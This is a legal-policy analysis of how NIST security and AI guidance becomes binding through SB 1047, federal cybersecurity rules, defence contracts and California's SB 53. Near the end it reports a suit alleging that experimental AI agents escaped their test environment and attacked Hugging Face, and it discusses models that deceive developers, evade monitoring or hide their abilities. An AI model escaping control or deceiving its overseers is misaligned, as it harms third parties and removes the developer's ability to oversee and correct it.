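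The larger change came at a hearing on 18 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out amendments that deleted the definition and the duty to implement. Instead, developers "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Frontier Model Division, NIST and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". The committee gave most of its major amendments a heading and an explanation, but not this one. At the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener accepted "the removal of covered guidance". The new sentence replaced the old clause on foreseeable risks, which had treated NIST's findings as notice of a danger, and reused part of that clause's list of organisations.

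In August 2024, the Appropriations Committee amended SB 1047 to require developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, and removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, traces many of these changes to proposals from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day.

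| Subject | Introduced, 7 February | Amended, 5 June | Passed, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | Implement all that is applicable | Implement all that is relevant to hazardous models | Consider |
| US AI Safety Institute | Risks it has identified count as foreseeable | NIST takes its place in the clause on foreseeable risks | Consider its guidance |
| Industry best practices | Implement, including standards that outside experts recognise | Implement those relevant to hazardous models | Consider |
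| Standards organisations | Implement their applicable safety standards | Take reasonably necessary measures "in light of" their guidance | Consider their guidance, if they are reputable |
| Guidance from the state | Implement | Implement all that is relevant to hazardous models | Consider |
| Level of safety | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Give reasonable assurance, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |

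The drafters used stronger language for auditors than for developers. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year for an audit "consistent with best practices for auditors" and with state regulations. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the state's audit rules as binding and its safety guidance for developers as voluntary. Auditing is an old profession with settled methods, so a court could have identified its best practices much more easily than those for frontier AI.

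### What a developer must do to "consider" guidance

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no court ever interpreted its "shall consider" clause. The clause applied to a developer "fulfilling its obligations under this chapter", which suggests that a developer had to look at the guidance whenever it wrote its safety protocol, tested a model or chose safeguards. It didn't have to follow the guidance, and thezvi called "shall consider" a "weak standard". But a developer that never opened NIST's documents would have broken the law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* uses weaker wording, stating that developers "should consider" guidance, which would make the clause a recommendation.

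The clause doesn't mention keeping a record of how the developer considered guidance. Elsewhere, the drafters explicitly required a developer to record the tests it used to assess a model's dangers, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep that information until five years after the model was no longer available. A court could infer that the drafters did not intend to require a record here.

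Other parts of the bill, though, would have made it hard for a developer to avoid keeping a record of how it considered guidance. The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary, describing "in detail" how it would fulfil its obligations, including the duty to consider guidance. The annual auditor would have checked compliance with the section that contained this duty, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance with that section. Since an auditor can't observe what managers considered, the auditor would presumably have asked for minutes or a memo.

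The law is less likely to have required the developer to give reasons for rejecting a particular recommendation. Courts expect something like reasons from government agencies. In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (1995), a federal appeals court held that an agency required to take certain factors into account must reach a considered conclusion about each one, but needn't give any factor a particular weight. But agencies routinely have to justify their decisions in court, and private companies generally don't.

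A closer comparison is California's law on benefit corporations, which are companies with a public purpose. Their directors "shall consider" how their decisions affect workers, customers and the environment, among others, but don't have to put any one group first. SB 1047 would have given developers similar freedom. The most natural reading is that a developer would have needed a real process for reviewing guidance and some evidence that it had used that process, but not a written defence of each departure from the guidance.

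On this reading, the company that kept no written security results could have satisfied the clause by describing in its protocol how it reviews guidance and showing the auditor that its managers had discussed MEASURE 2.7. Under the February version, the same company would have been in breach if MEASURE 2.7 was "applicable" to it, as it almost certainly was.

The penalties for ignoring guidance were also weak. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer could be fined for breaking its safety duties only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. To win a fine for failure to consider guidance, the attorney general would have had to show that reading it would have changed the developer's actions and that this change would have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the most likely remedy was an injunction that in effect ordered the developer to read the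 guidance.

Companies that operate large computing clusters faced a more direct penalty than frontier developers. A separate section gave them almost the same duty to consider guidance, and a first violation of that section could bring a fine of up to $50,000 even if it caused no harm. A cloud provider could therefore have paid a fine for ignoring NIST guidance when the frontier developer renting its computers would not.

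### Guidance and reasonable care

The duty to consider guidance would have mattered more in an argument about reasonable care, which means roughly the care that a sensible person would take in the same situation. The final bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken it:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it followed that protocol;
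- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

NIST isn't on this list. A developer's lawyer could have argued that the omission was deliberate, since the legislature had named NIST in the earlier clause. The attorney general could have answered that nothing in the text made the list complete, and that a judge can't assess the "quality" of a protocol without comparing it to something. thezvi similarly read the clause as confirming that guidance helps determine what is reasonable but doesn't bind anyone. This is the better reading, because otherwise the duty to consider guidance would have had little purpose. Even so, NIST's documents would only have been evidence, and whether a developer followed them would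 not have settled whether it had been careful.

Reasonable care would also have caught some failures that MEASURE 2.7 misses. The two engineers who spent an afternoon on security and wrote a memo have arguably achieved NIST's outcome. But a court applying the bill's list would have asked how rigorous their work was and what rival developers did, and their afternoon would have looked very poor beside a rival's two months. The company with thorough but unwritten tests would have done well on rigour but badly on documentation. A judge might have accepted its fear of theft as a reason, or might have asked why it couldn't keep the results on a computer with no internet connection.

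A developer's records of how it considered guidance could have hurt it as well as helped it. A memo explaining why a recommended test was unsuitable is good evidence of care, but one that rejects the test because of its cost could be very damaging after a disaster, since it would prove that the company knew about the precaution. Company lawyers might well have responded by keeping meeting minutes short and bland.

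### The veto

By August, opponents were using voluntary guidance to argue against having a state law at all. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told legislators that the federal government was already acting, and pointed to draft US AI Safety Institute guidance that the Commerce Department had released in July. They still opposed the bill after the change from "implement" to "consider", and their letter called it "fundamentally flawed".

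Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he rejected the claim that California had no role to play, but wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He, too, mentioned the institute, noting that it was developing guidance on national security risks.

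The Chamber cited the first draft of AI 800-1, which is still unfinished more than two years later. A law can require developers to consider unfinished guidance, because they can read a draft and decide how much of it to use. A state that waits for the final version before legislating may wait a long time. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill required large developers to describe their approach to outside standards rather than to consider them.

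## How NIST's cybersecurity guidance became binding

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given NIST's AI guidance a little legal weight in California. NIST's cybersecurity guidance has had far more legal weight for two decades, although NIST cannot enforce it. Congress, presidents and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used their own powers to make others follow it.

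### Federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress updated in 2014, requires federal agencies to protect their information in proportion to the harm that a breach could do. Agencies must also comply with the security standards that NIST develops, as NIST explains on its page about the Act, and these duties extend to systems that a contractor runs for an agency. A NIST document becomes binding on an agency in four steps:

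1. NIST drafts a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), and the Secretary of Commerce uses a power from Congress to make it compulsory for agencies.
2. Under one of these standards, FIPS 200 of March 2006, an agency has to sort its systems by how much damage a security failure would cause.
3. The agency then applies a matching set of controls from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security safeguards, and adapts the set to its own circumstances. The IT Law Wiki's *FIPS 200* describes this procedure.
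4. Inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside the agencies, evaluate the results every year.

SP 800-53 is guidance, but agencies have to use it because a compulsory standard refers to it. OMB separately requires agencies to follow NIST's guidelines. But NIST wrote in a note archived in 2009 that its guidance leaves agencies "some latitude", so two agencies can adopt different safeguards and both comply. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's role includes helping agencies comply and researching security weaknesses. An agency that does badly has to answer to OMB and Congress.

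The Cybersecurity Framework became binding on agencies more directly. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and NIST published it a year later. In May 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required every agency head to use the framework, "or any successor document", to manage cybersecurity risk. Each agency also had to report to OMB and the Department of Homeland Security within 90 days on how it was managing that risk. The order left the framework voluntary for private companies. Because the order covered successor documents, agencies had to use version 2.0 when NIST published it in 2024, without another order.

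### Defence contracts

FISMA doesn't cover a company that makes aircraft parts and keeps the Pentagon's drawings on its own network. The Department of Defense imposes security requirements on these companies through a contract clause in its purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a contractor to "provide adequate security", according to the copy in the Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security controls.

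The standard for adequate security has changed. An early version of the clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), included a table of minimum controls from SP 800-53. In 2015 the department replaced the table with a reference to SP 800-171, a shorter document that NIST had just written for organisations outside government. It has 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. NIST only recommended that agencies use these requirements in contracts, but the department required its contractors to implement them by the end of 2017.

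A company accepts this duty by bidding, because in submitting an offer it represents that it will implement SP 800-171. It can ask to depart from NIST's text by explaining in writing how a different safeguard would work equally well. An official decides before the award whether to accept the substitute. If accepted, the substitute becomes part of the contract.

The department also controls which edition applies. The clause used to refer to whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids. The department later fixed the reference at Revision 2, as shown in *Class Deviation*, a notice from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for defence companies. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but contractors still have to meet Revision 2.

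For years the department mostly trusted contractors' assurances that they met the requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors didn't implement them consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Since late 2020 many contractors have had to give the department a compliance score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the score can fall as low as −203.

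### When a contractor's score is false

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. If a contractor sends the Navy an invoice while hiding that it hasn't met the contract's security requirements, the invoice may be a false claim, provided the requirements mattered to the government's decision to pay.

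LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, provided logistics services to the Navy and gave itself a perfect score of 110. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that the department's own assessors audited the company in 2024 and gave it a negative score. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, a company with a score below zero has failed at least 23 of the 110 requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the government's allegations covered two contracts and claims for payment from May 2021 to March 2025. On 18 June 2026, the Department of Justice announced that LOGZONE would pay $507,144 to settle the allegations, which no court had ruled on.

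Other cases have cost more. In May 2025, a contractor and the company that had bought part of its business settled a whistleblower's allegations about SP 800-171 for $8.4 million, according to Mayer Brown. In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over cybersecurity requirements in a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

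A contractor can be liable even without a breach, because the government's case rests on the contract, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out. But enforcement is rare. The firm counted seven cyber-fraud settlements in 2025, across several industries, while GAO puts the number of companies supplying the Department of Defense at about 200,000. Most of the cases began with whistleblowers, so a contractor that submits a false score has a good chance of escaping notice if no employee reports it.

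### Certification by outsiders

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) was supposed to catch false scores before the department awarded a contract. Congress called for such a framework in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. After years of redesign, the department began the first phase on 10 November 2025. CMMC mainly changes who checks compliance with existing security requirements, and adds few new ones.

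| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who was to check | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a federal contract | 15 basic ones from federal purchasing rules | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years | Self-assessment only |
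| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

A purchaser can make only part of a NIST document binding. SP 800-172 contains 35 recommendations for defending against the most capable attackers. For Level 3, the department required 24 of them and left the other 11 as advice.

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the phase that would have made outside certification a general requirement four months later. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The duty to protect information stayed in place. Contractors must still assess themselves against SP 800-171, and the government will carry out some assessments itself,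 according to the Department of War's *About CMMC* page.

By then outside firms had certified about 2,000 contractors at Level 2, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessors. The Cyber AB would lose its purpose if certification ended, but its argument against self-assessment is still persuasive, partly because it criticises its own self-assessments. It had to meet SP 800-171 itself, and found that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a gap to their managers are often reporting their own failure. Some firms that applied to become assessors failed the government's assessment.

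The best recent figures on compliance come from a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors, published by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average score rose to 51, from 33 the year before. A company with 51 points still fails to meet at least 12 of the 110 requirements, years after the deadline. The share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The prospect of an outside assessment six months later may have made them check their scores more carefully, but the survey can't show this. Only 1% said they were completely prepared for certification.

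Certification therefore gave the department independent evidence about some 2,000 companies and may have made others more honest. These figures don't show whether certified contractors suffer fewer break-ins. A certificate also describes a network only as it was when assessed. The Cyber AB complains that contractors have to pay for another full assessment if they significantly change a certified network, which discourages them from improving security.

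Estimates of the cost differ widely. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, according to GAO. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The larger figure may include much of the cost of meeting the requirements. If most of the money goes toward meeting them, suspending the assessments saves less than it appears to, because contractors still have to meet all 110 requirements.

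The department's consultation partly supports this reading. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which backed the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But when officials summarised 997 responses, they recorded assessment fees as only one of several costs, with frequent complaints about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's account of press reports on those summaries, also lists reforms proposed by a task force, including a narrower restart of outside certification and a move to Revision 3. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes them as short- and medium-term steps. The department had adopted none of them by the end of October.

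### How far contracts reach AI developers

An AI developer with a defence contract may already have to follow SP 800-171, but only on systems that hold the department's sensitive information or help to protect it. These systems usually don't include the computers on which the developer trains and stores its commercial models. It could therefore honestly report a score of 110 for a small, well-guarded network while keeping its most valuable model weights on a much less secure one.

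Congress addressed this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 directs the department to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then add the framework to DFARS and CMMC. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of its security requirements against their benefits.

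Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the AI systems the department uses, covering risks such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes this policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) puts the deadline at 180 days after the act became law, which means mid-June 2026.

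Neither section lists controls for a developer to follow. Section 1513 will bind a developer only after the department has written the framework, turned it into a contract clause and put that clause in the developer's contract. The law firm Freshfields expects "a similar story" to cybersecurity, where companies accept security terms without understanding them and later settle with the Department of Justice. That seems likely if the requirements are specific. The suspension of outside certification makes it harder to predict who would check compliance.

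The department can also buy AI without using these clauses. In June 2025 it announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The agreement was an "other transaction", a kind of deal that is generally exempt from the normal purchasing rules. Security terms bind the developer in such a deal only if the two sides negotiate them.

Two OMB memoranda on AI purchasing apply to the rest of the federal government, but neither contains anything like SP 800-171's list of security requirements. M-25-22, from April 2025, directs agencies to include contract terms on the use of government data, dependence on a single supplier and continued testing. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality when agencies buy large language models.

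A developer can avoid even a strict contract clause by not selling to the government, but it can't opt out of a statute such as SB 53. A developer that does sell to the government might apply the same safeguards to all its models because running two systems is expensive, but a contract limited to one product wouldn't require it to.

### Comparing SP 800-171 with the AI RMF

The legal mechanism would work equally well for AI. A president could order agencies to use the AI RMF, just as Executive Order 13800 made them use the Cybersecurity Framework in 2017, and a department could write it into its contracts. Both frameworks describe outcomes and let each organisation choose its own targets, so an order to use the AI RMF would probably produce reports from agencies on how they manage risk, as the 2017 order asked for.

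SP 800-171 is a different kind of document, with requirements that an assessor can check point by point. Requirement 3.5.3, for example, calls for multifactor authentication, meaning that a user needs something more than a password, such as a code from a phone. NIST's assessment guide divides this requirement into four points. The assessor checks whether the company has identified its privileged accounts, which belong to administrators, and whether it uses multifactor authentication for direct logins to those accounts, for network logins to those accounts, and for network logins by ordinary users. Two competent assessors should usually agree on the answers. The guide has 320 such points in total.

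Nobody could check compliance with MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF in this way, which also makes enforcement harder. LOGZONE's score of 110 was a specific claim that auditors could check against its computers. If an AI developer told the Pentagon that it "uses the AI RMF", a prosecutor would struggle to prove the statement false unless the developer had done almost nothing.

SP 800-171 also has vague passages. It requires contractors to assess risk "periodically" but sets no interval, and The Cyber AB found it hard to tell how detailed its documents had to be. Although SP 800-171 is much clearer than the AI RMF, contractors using it still reported scores that they later doubted, so a checklist isn't enough without an independent check.

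Someone could write a comparable checklist for protecting model weights, since much of the work consists of familiar tasks such as restricting access and keeping logs. The framework under section 1513 may be such a checklist. A checklist for assessing what a model can do would be much harder to write. An assessor can confirm in an afternoon that administrators need a second code to log in, but determining whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent takes specialists and considerable judgement.

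## State laws that make developers disclose how they use standards

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much less of large frontier developers than the Pentagon requires of its contractors. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Each developer must write, publish and follow its own safety rules. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

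### From the statute to a published framework

The main duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, under which a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the first of which is outside standards. The others include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of third-party assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models that the developer uses internally.

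In practice, a developer goes through these steps:

1. It works out whether it is over the law's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.
2. It publishes the framework on its website. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.
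3. It reports on each new model. No later than the release, it publishes a "transparency report" that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework.
4. It reports to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
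5. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
6. It answers for breaches. According to a California Legislature analysis, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement or breaking its own framework.

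Outsiders can't always tell which companies the law applies to. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. A company such as Google easily passes the revenue threshold, but the law doesn't make developers publish how much computing power they used to train a model, even in the transparency report, which must list the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The legislature seems to have noticed the problem, since the Department of Technology must consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company.

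The framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
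- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

Much of NIST's AI RMF, including its material on privacy and harmful bias, therefore has little to do with an SB 53 framework.

The law sets a minimum for the content by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. A web page saying that the company has no such protocols wouldn't qualify. Above that minimum, developers have a lot of freedom. The Assembly's analysts read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the level of detail as one of the choices California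 still faces in carrying out the law.

### What counts as an "industry-consensus best practice"

SB 53 doesn't name NIST or define the three kinds of outside standard that a framework has to address. Commentators sometimes fill in the names, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* does when it states that the framework must outline how the developer aligns with recognised standards such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. That is a reasonable guess at what a developer will write about, but it goes further than the statute, which doesn't require developers to align with any standard.

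ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, but the AI RMF may not count as a "national standard" because NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance. A draft such as AI 800-1 is even less likely to count. A court may never have to decide, because a developer can state that it doesn't use the AI RMF.

"Industry-consensus best practices" is the vaguest of the terms. Suppose there are five large frontier developers. Three hire outside specialists to attack their systems before every release, one does so only for its most capable models, and one relies on its own staff. Whether outside testing is a consensus practice depends on what "consensus" means. OMB's Circular A-119 defines it as general agreement reached through an open process with appeals, and outside testing doesn't meet that definition because nobody has held such a process. It may qualify if consensus just means common practice, but companies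 keep many of their security practices secret, so neither a developer nor a judge could reliably count how many follow a given one.

A common practice can also be a poor one. If all five companies gave their testers two days, that would be the consensus, even if two days were too short. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one publicly known large developer, so that company's practice alone would have been the consensus.

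The legislature's findings in SB 53 give developers only a little guidance on what to put in a frontier AI framework. In AGORA's text, the legislature describes the "creation, use, and publication" of these frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. It also calls for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 makes reporting mandatory, but it standardises the headings of a framework much more than the content.

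This vagueness is less risky for developers than it was in the first version of SB 1047, under which a company that misjudged industry practice could have faced a large penalty. A developer that overlooks a best practice does not violate SB 53. But people who read the frameworks can see that a company "considers industry best practices" without learning which ones, or whether the company adopted any of them. The law could have required developers to list the outside documents they had reviewed and mark each as adopted, partly adopted or rejected. That would have given readers far more information while still leaving every decision to the developer.

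### The developer's own promise

The part of SB 53 that controls a developer's conduct is the text that the developer writes for itself. Imagine four frameworks, each with a different statement about security:

| Statement in the framework | What the attorney general could enforce |
|---|---|
| "We have reviewed the AI RMF and do not use it." | Nothing, if the statement is true |
| "We draw on the AI RMF where appropriate." | Almost nothing, unless the company has ignored the AI RMF entirely |
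| "We evaluate and document our security in line with MEASURE 2.7." | The evaluation or the record, if either is missing |
| "Before each release, outside specialists spend six weeks trying to steal the weights, and we keep a written report." | The length of the test, the use of outsiders and the report |

The developer that promises six weeks of outside testing is probably the most careful of the four, but it takes the greatest legal risk. It would break the law if its specialists stopped after five weeks, while the developer that doesn't use the AI RMF could skip the same test without penalty. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove numbers and deadlines from the company's framework and change "we will" to "we may".

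Disclosure laws also put some pressure on developers to be specific. A framework has to describe the developer's approach to third-party assessors and to protecting model weights. Customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that says nothing definite about theft of model weights will look worse than a rival that describes its tests. This pressure depends on people who read frameworks closely and have some influence over the company, and it may be weak for a developer with few serious competitors.

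The penalty adds little to the pressure on developers to comply. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but the Assembly committee lists the cut to $1 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. For the smallest developer that the law treats as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, for instance one for each model released without the promised test.

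A developer can also change its promise. Suppose the company with the six-week test plans to release a model on 10 March, and decides on 1 March to shorten the test to one week. It can amend its framework, release the model on schedule, and publish the amended framework on 31 March. For three weeks after the release, the public could be reading a promise that the company had already dropped. The transparency report released with the model has to summarise the steps the company took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice the difference. The company also has to justify the change, but section 22757.12 sets no criteria for an adequate justification.

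The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework could still be liable even if it sincerely believes it has complied.

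### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The distinction between statements and conduct became relevant within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous abilities and sets out safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking that framework, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

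The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

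OpenAI also said that indirect tests and its own experts' judgement had shown no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the framework's text was unambiguous.

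If the attorney general brought this case, a judge would have to interpret OpenAI's internal policy much as judges interpret statutes. OpenAI's argument that the policy is ambiguous has a weakness, since OpenAI wrote the text and could have corrected it before the release. However, courts are often reluctant to penalise a defendant for breaking an unclear rule. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's public statement that it had complied, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to apply the safeguards if the framework required them.

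The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a developer only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", and can change the plan as needed.

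In Nolan's account, the whole dispute concerned OpenAI's own words, and nobody accused the company of departing from a NIST document, an ISO standard or an industry best practice. If NIST had published a method for measuring long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's framework had adopted it, the two sides could have argued about a test result instead of what the company had meant. An attorney general would have found it much easier to decide whether to sue.

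### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

In November 2026 California did sue OpenAI, over a more serious event. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

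The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisance, not SB 53. But some of the alleged conduct is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state still has to prove these allegations.

SB 53's narrow definitions may partly explain why the state relied on older laws. In AGORA's text, the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Hugging Face attack would qualify only if it did more than $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside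 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack might fit that description, but OpenAI would have many grounds to dispute it.

Shortly before it passed the bill, the legislature limited some of these categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's list of late changes. This spares developers from reporting many small failures, but it also leaves out some near misses, which are often the most useful incidents for a regulator to study because they show what could go wrong before anyone is hurt. The attorney general now complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A broader duty to report might have given the state some of the information it sought without a lawsuit.

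The public will learn less than the state, because incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Outsiders who suspect that a developer has broken its framework will therefore depend heavily on employees, much as the government does when defence contractors submit false security scores. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from that protection, even though developers may rely on them for testing.

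### Federal guidance in place of state rules

One part of SB 53, the section on incidents, could make a voluntary federal document directly binding on a developer. A frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the office accept a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" instead of these rules.

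Before a developer can follow a federal document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, the office must adopt a regulation designating that document. It can do so only if the document is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that wants to use the document then declares this to the office. From that point, the developer satisfies California's reporting rules to the extent that it follows the document, and any failure to follow it violates California law.

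If NIST published guidance recommending that developers report serious incidents to a federal agency within ten days, no developer would have to follow it. But if California designated the guidance and a developer chose to rely on it, that developer would break state law, though no federal rule, by reporting on the eleventh day. The guidance would then be a mandatory reference, but only for developers that had made that choice.

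The federal document doesn't have to provide for reports to California. A developer could therefore report only to the federal government, and the state's emergency office might know less about incidents than it does under its own rules.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026, is an obvious candidate for designation because it recommends notifying the government after an incident. To qualify, its advice on reporting would have to be about as strict as California's requirements. A document that recommended notification without setting a deadline would probably not qualify. California has to cancel a designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, for example because an agency has extended a ten-day deadline to two months.

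Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, treats such designations as a future step. New York's clause, like California's, covers only incident reporting. Illinois also lets qualifying federal standards replace its rules on frontier AI frameworks and audits.

According to the firm, these clauses give the states a legal advantage. Federal law can displace state law that conflicts with it, even when Congress doesn't say so, and a state law that already accepts equivalent federal rules is less likely to conflict. The clauses also let state officials decide which federal documents are strict enough.

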